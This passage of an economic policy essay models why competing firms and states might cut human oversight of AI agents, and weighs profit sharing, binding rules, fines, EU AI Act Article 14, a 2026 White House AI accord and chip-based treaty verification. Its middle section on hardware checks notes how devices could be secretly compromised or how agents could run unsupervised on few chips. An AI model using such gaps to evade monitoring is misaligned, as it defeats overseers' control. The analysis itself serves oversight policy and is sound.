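At w = 0.5, this effective weight falls to the tipping point of 0.25 when θ is about 0.22, and to zero when θ is 1/3. Suppose each firm gives the other a quarter of its payoff and A alone cuts oversight. A earns 9 and B earns 6 before sharing, and 8.25 and 6.75 after it. A's utility is 8.25 − 0.5 × 6.75 = 4.875, slightly less than the 5 it gets if both keep their reviewers.

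Firms that care more about standing have to share more: the necessary fraction is 0.38 at w = 0.75 and 0.46 at w = 0.9. For a firm that cares only about standing, sharing has no effect until θ reaches one half, when both firms always end up level and so the firm no longer minds what either does.

Sharing profit also reduces the reward for useful work. At w = 0.5 and θ = 0.22, each dollar A earns raises its utility by only 67 cents. Founders who work late to improve the product would do all of that work for less of the return. Competition authorities might also object, because two firms that split their profits have little reason to compete on price.

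States can share gains more easily than companies because antitrust law doesn't restrict them. In Waltz's example of a gain divided two to one, a state with w = 0.6 refuses the smaller share but accepts it with a side payment of 0.125 from its partner. Such a small payment is enough because it raises the state's own gain and also reduces its partner's. If the two sides divide the gain equally, both will accept any deal that enlarges the total, as long as w is below 1.

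### Rules that bind both sides

If a rule forbids both A and B to cut oversight, each earns 10 instead of the 5 it would earn if both cut. The gap between them is zero in either case, so the rule raises each firm's utility by 5·(1 − w). This gain is positive for any w below 1, so even a highly competitive firm can accept the rule.

However, the rule is worth little to each firm when w is high. Its value to each falls from 2.5 at w = 0.5 to 0.5 at w = 0.9. If complying costs A $60,000 a year more than it costs B, A rejects the rule at w = 0.9, even though it would earn $440,000 more with the rule than without it.

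The same preference can lead a firm to support a bad rule. Suppose a rule prevents no accidents and costs A 1 and B 3. A supports the rule if its weight is above one third. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), seems to have a similar worry. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors.

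Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report series on hardware safeguards for AI chips, ask how good the checking must be for two powers to keep an agreement on AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A side that breaks the agreement first has a chance q of winning the race that follows, which is close to 50% if the other side notices quickly. The agreement is stable if

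V·(1 − D)·q < 1

where V is the value of winning and D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. With V = 1.5 and D = 10%, q must stay below 74%.

That calculation gives standing no separate weight. If V is the absolute value of winning and each side subtracts w times the other's payoff, the limit on q falls to 64% at w = 0.25, 58% at w = 0.5 and 50% at w = 1. Two governments that care strongly about the gap would therefore need to detect a breach almost immediately. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than to AI, and this also makes breaking the agreement more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

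A side that is already ahead has a further reason to stay out. With an 80% chance of winning and V = 1.5, it would join only if D were above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the side that is behind could then offer concessions, which are another form of the side payment in Waltz's example.

The proposed checking relies on a security processor attached to each AI chip, which can certify what the chip has run. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Agreements could use the processors only to report violations, or also to block them. Blocking is safer as long as it works, but a side that secretly bypassed it would have a larger head start than under reporting alone, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

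Secret chips are the main gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. It would oblige states to gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored places, monitor the supply chain and help verify how the chips are used. Monitoring chips is feasible because a few companies dominate their production. It would do less for human oversight, since training a frontier model takes a great many chips but running an unsupervised agent takes few. Aarne and Petrie note that compromising even a few devices would be enough to break rules about how AI is used.

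No chip can verify that a person read a command before approving it. An inspector could find a recorded approval for every action and still not know whether the engineer had read the commands. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would have left complete approval records.

### When an outsider can still cut

A rule that binds only A fails if A cares strongly about its standing relative to B. At w = 0.5, A would still prefer to cut oversight once B has, even at a loss to itself, so it would lobby for repeal or look for a loophole.

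With three firms, a rule that binds only two can still be worth having. Suppose the rule binds A and B to keep oversight, and C cuts it. C earns 9 and the others earn 7 each. If all three cut oversight, each would earn 3. A and B prefer the rule to a general race if the weight they put on relative standing is below 0.8. Above that, they would rather all three earn 3 than earn 7 while C earns 9. A rule that also bound C would be acceptable at any weight below 1.

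C has no reason to join at w = 0.5, since its utility is 5.5 outside and 5 inside. A would also gain by leaving if B stayed, since its utility would rise from 3 to 3.5. The rule between A and B therefore lasts only if each expects its own departure to end the rule, or if a court can enforce it.

### Article 14 and the White House accord

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The degree of oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action.

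The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU AI Act has both features that the algebra supports, a penalty and a rule that applies to every competitor in the market. It covers suppliers outside the EU that sell there, so a European firm doesn't lose its home customers to a foreign one that has cut oversight. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

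Booking software is not on the list. If it were, and A had a turnover of $5 million, the largest fine would be $150,000, or 1.5 units. At w = 0.5, that would deter A if the authorities caught more than two cuts in three. At w = 0.75, deterring A takes a fine of 2 units, so the largest fine would be too small even if the authorities caught every cut. Outside the EU, A and B could still compete without reviewers.

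The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use,
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work,
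- an independent external auditor,
- a committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of these layers requires a person to approve what an AI system does. The closest provision in the text is a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could keep that promise with automated checks alone.

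Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and leaves open what the auditors must test. In the base game, F is zero, and a company with w = 0.5 still gains 1 by cutting oversight. A company that breaks a public promise may lose some trust, but that loss would have to be worth at least 1 to change its choice.

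The accord has since become more specific. According to a White House statement of 3 December, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Audits could help even without fines, because firms that compete year after year can respond if they learn that a rival has cut oversight. But under the accord the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and rivals may never see them.

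Firms that only deploy AI, like A and B, have not signed the accord. Crowell & Moring observe that the accord's signatories claim to speak for those who train and deploy frontier models, and that many more companies deploy them than train them. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, so even a mild agreement among competitors carries a legal risk unless a government imposes or approves it.

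### Taxing the pursuit of standing

The economist Robert Frank has long argued that governments should tax spending whose main effect is on rank. When one family buys a larger house, the neighbors' houses look smaller, and the neighbors spend more to keep up. If everyone does this, nobody's position changes and everyone has less money for other things. Frank compares the loss of rank to pollution, a cost that buyers impose on others without paying for it, and he favors a steeply progressive tax on consumption. He also cites Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players who skate without helmets to gain a slight edge but vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

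At w = 0.5, A and B are like the hockey players, since each dismisses its reviewers but would vote for a rule that stopped both from doing so.

Critics reply that standing is a poor ground for public policy. If falling behind counts as harm, every success harms somebody, and the same reasoning would justify taxing people for studying hard or inventing a better product. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude envy and malice from any measure of social welfare. Others doubt that a tax would end competition for standing, since people who cannot compete over houses can compete over something else. Similarly, a firm that had to keep its reviewers could cut spending on pre-release testing instead.

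For most weights, the two sides can agree on a charge for cutting oversight without settling this. A charge equal to the shared harm that falls on the rival (2 in the running example) covers only accident costs, not standing. If it is paid to the state, it deters every firm with a weight below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the fine has to exceed that harm, and the excess serves only to outweigh a wish to be ahead. Frank's argument would support the excess, and his critics would object to it. Compensation avoids the dispute, because paying the 2 to the rival instead deters firms at every weight up to 1.

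The critics' stronger point is about cuts that are real improvements. At a real gain of 7, both firms earn 11 without reviewers and 10 with them. At w = 0.5, a fine of 3 would leave each firm with 8 and would not stop the cuts. A fine above 7, or a flat ban, would stop them, and each firm would give up $100,000 a year. Only a fine of exactly 6 would stop wasteful cuts and still allow improvements at w = 0.5, and the required fine changes with the weight. Making each firm compensate its rival for the whole loss works at every weight, because firms that both cut pay each other the same amount and keep their gain.

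Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about short races. They find that regulation helps only in the range of risk where unsafe development spreads and leaves everyone worse off, and that it can do harm at lower risks. But they count only what the developers earn. A regulator that also counted the losses of others, such as the hotels, would find fewer cases in which unsafe development brings a net gain worth protecting.

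If automated checks catch more dangerous commands than people do, as in Anthropic's study, a charge on every cut in human approval would penalize some firms for replacing a weaker safeguard with a stronger one. A charge on accidents would avoid this problem, but it comes after the damage. Article 14 falls between the two because it requires oversight that is effective and proportionate to the risk. That standard can accommodate automated checks on routine commands, but it also gives a firm that wants to be ahead more room to argue that its remaining reviewers are enough.
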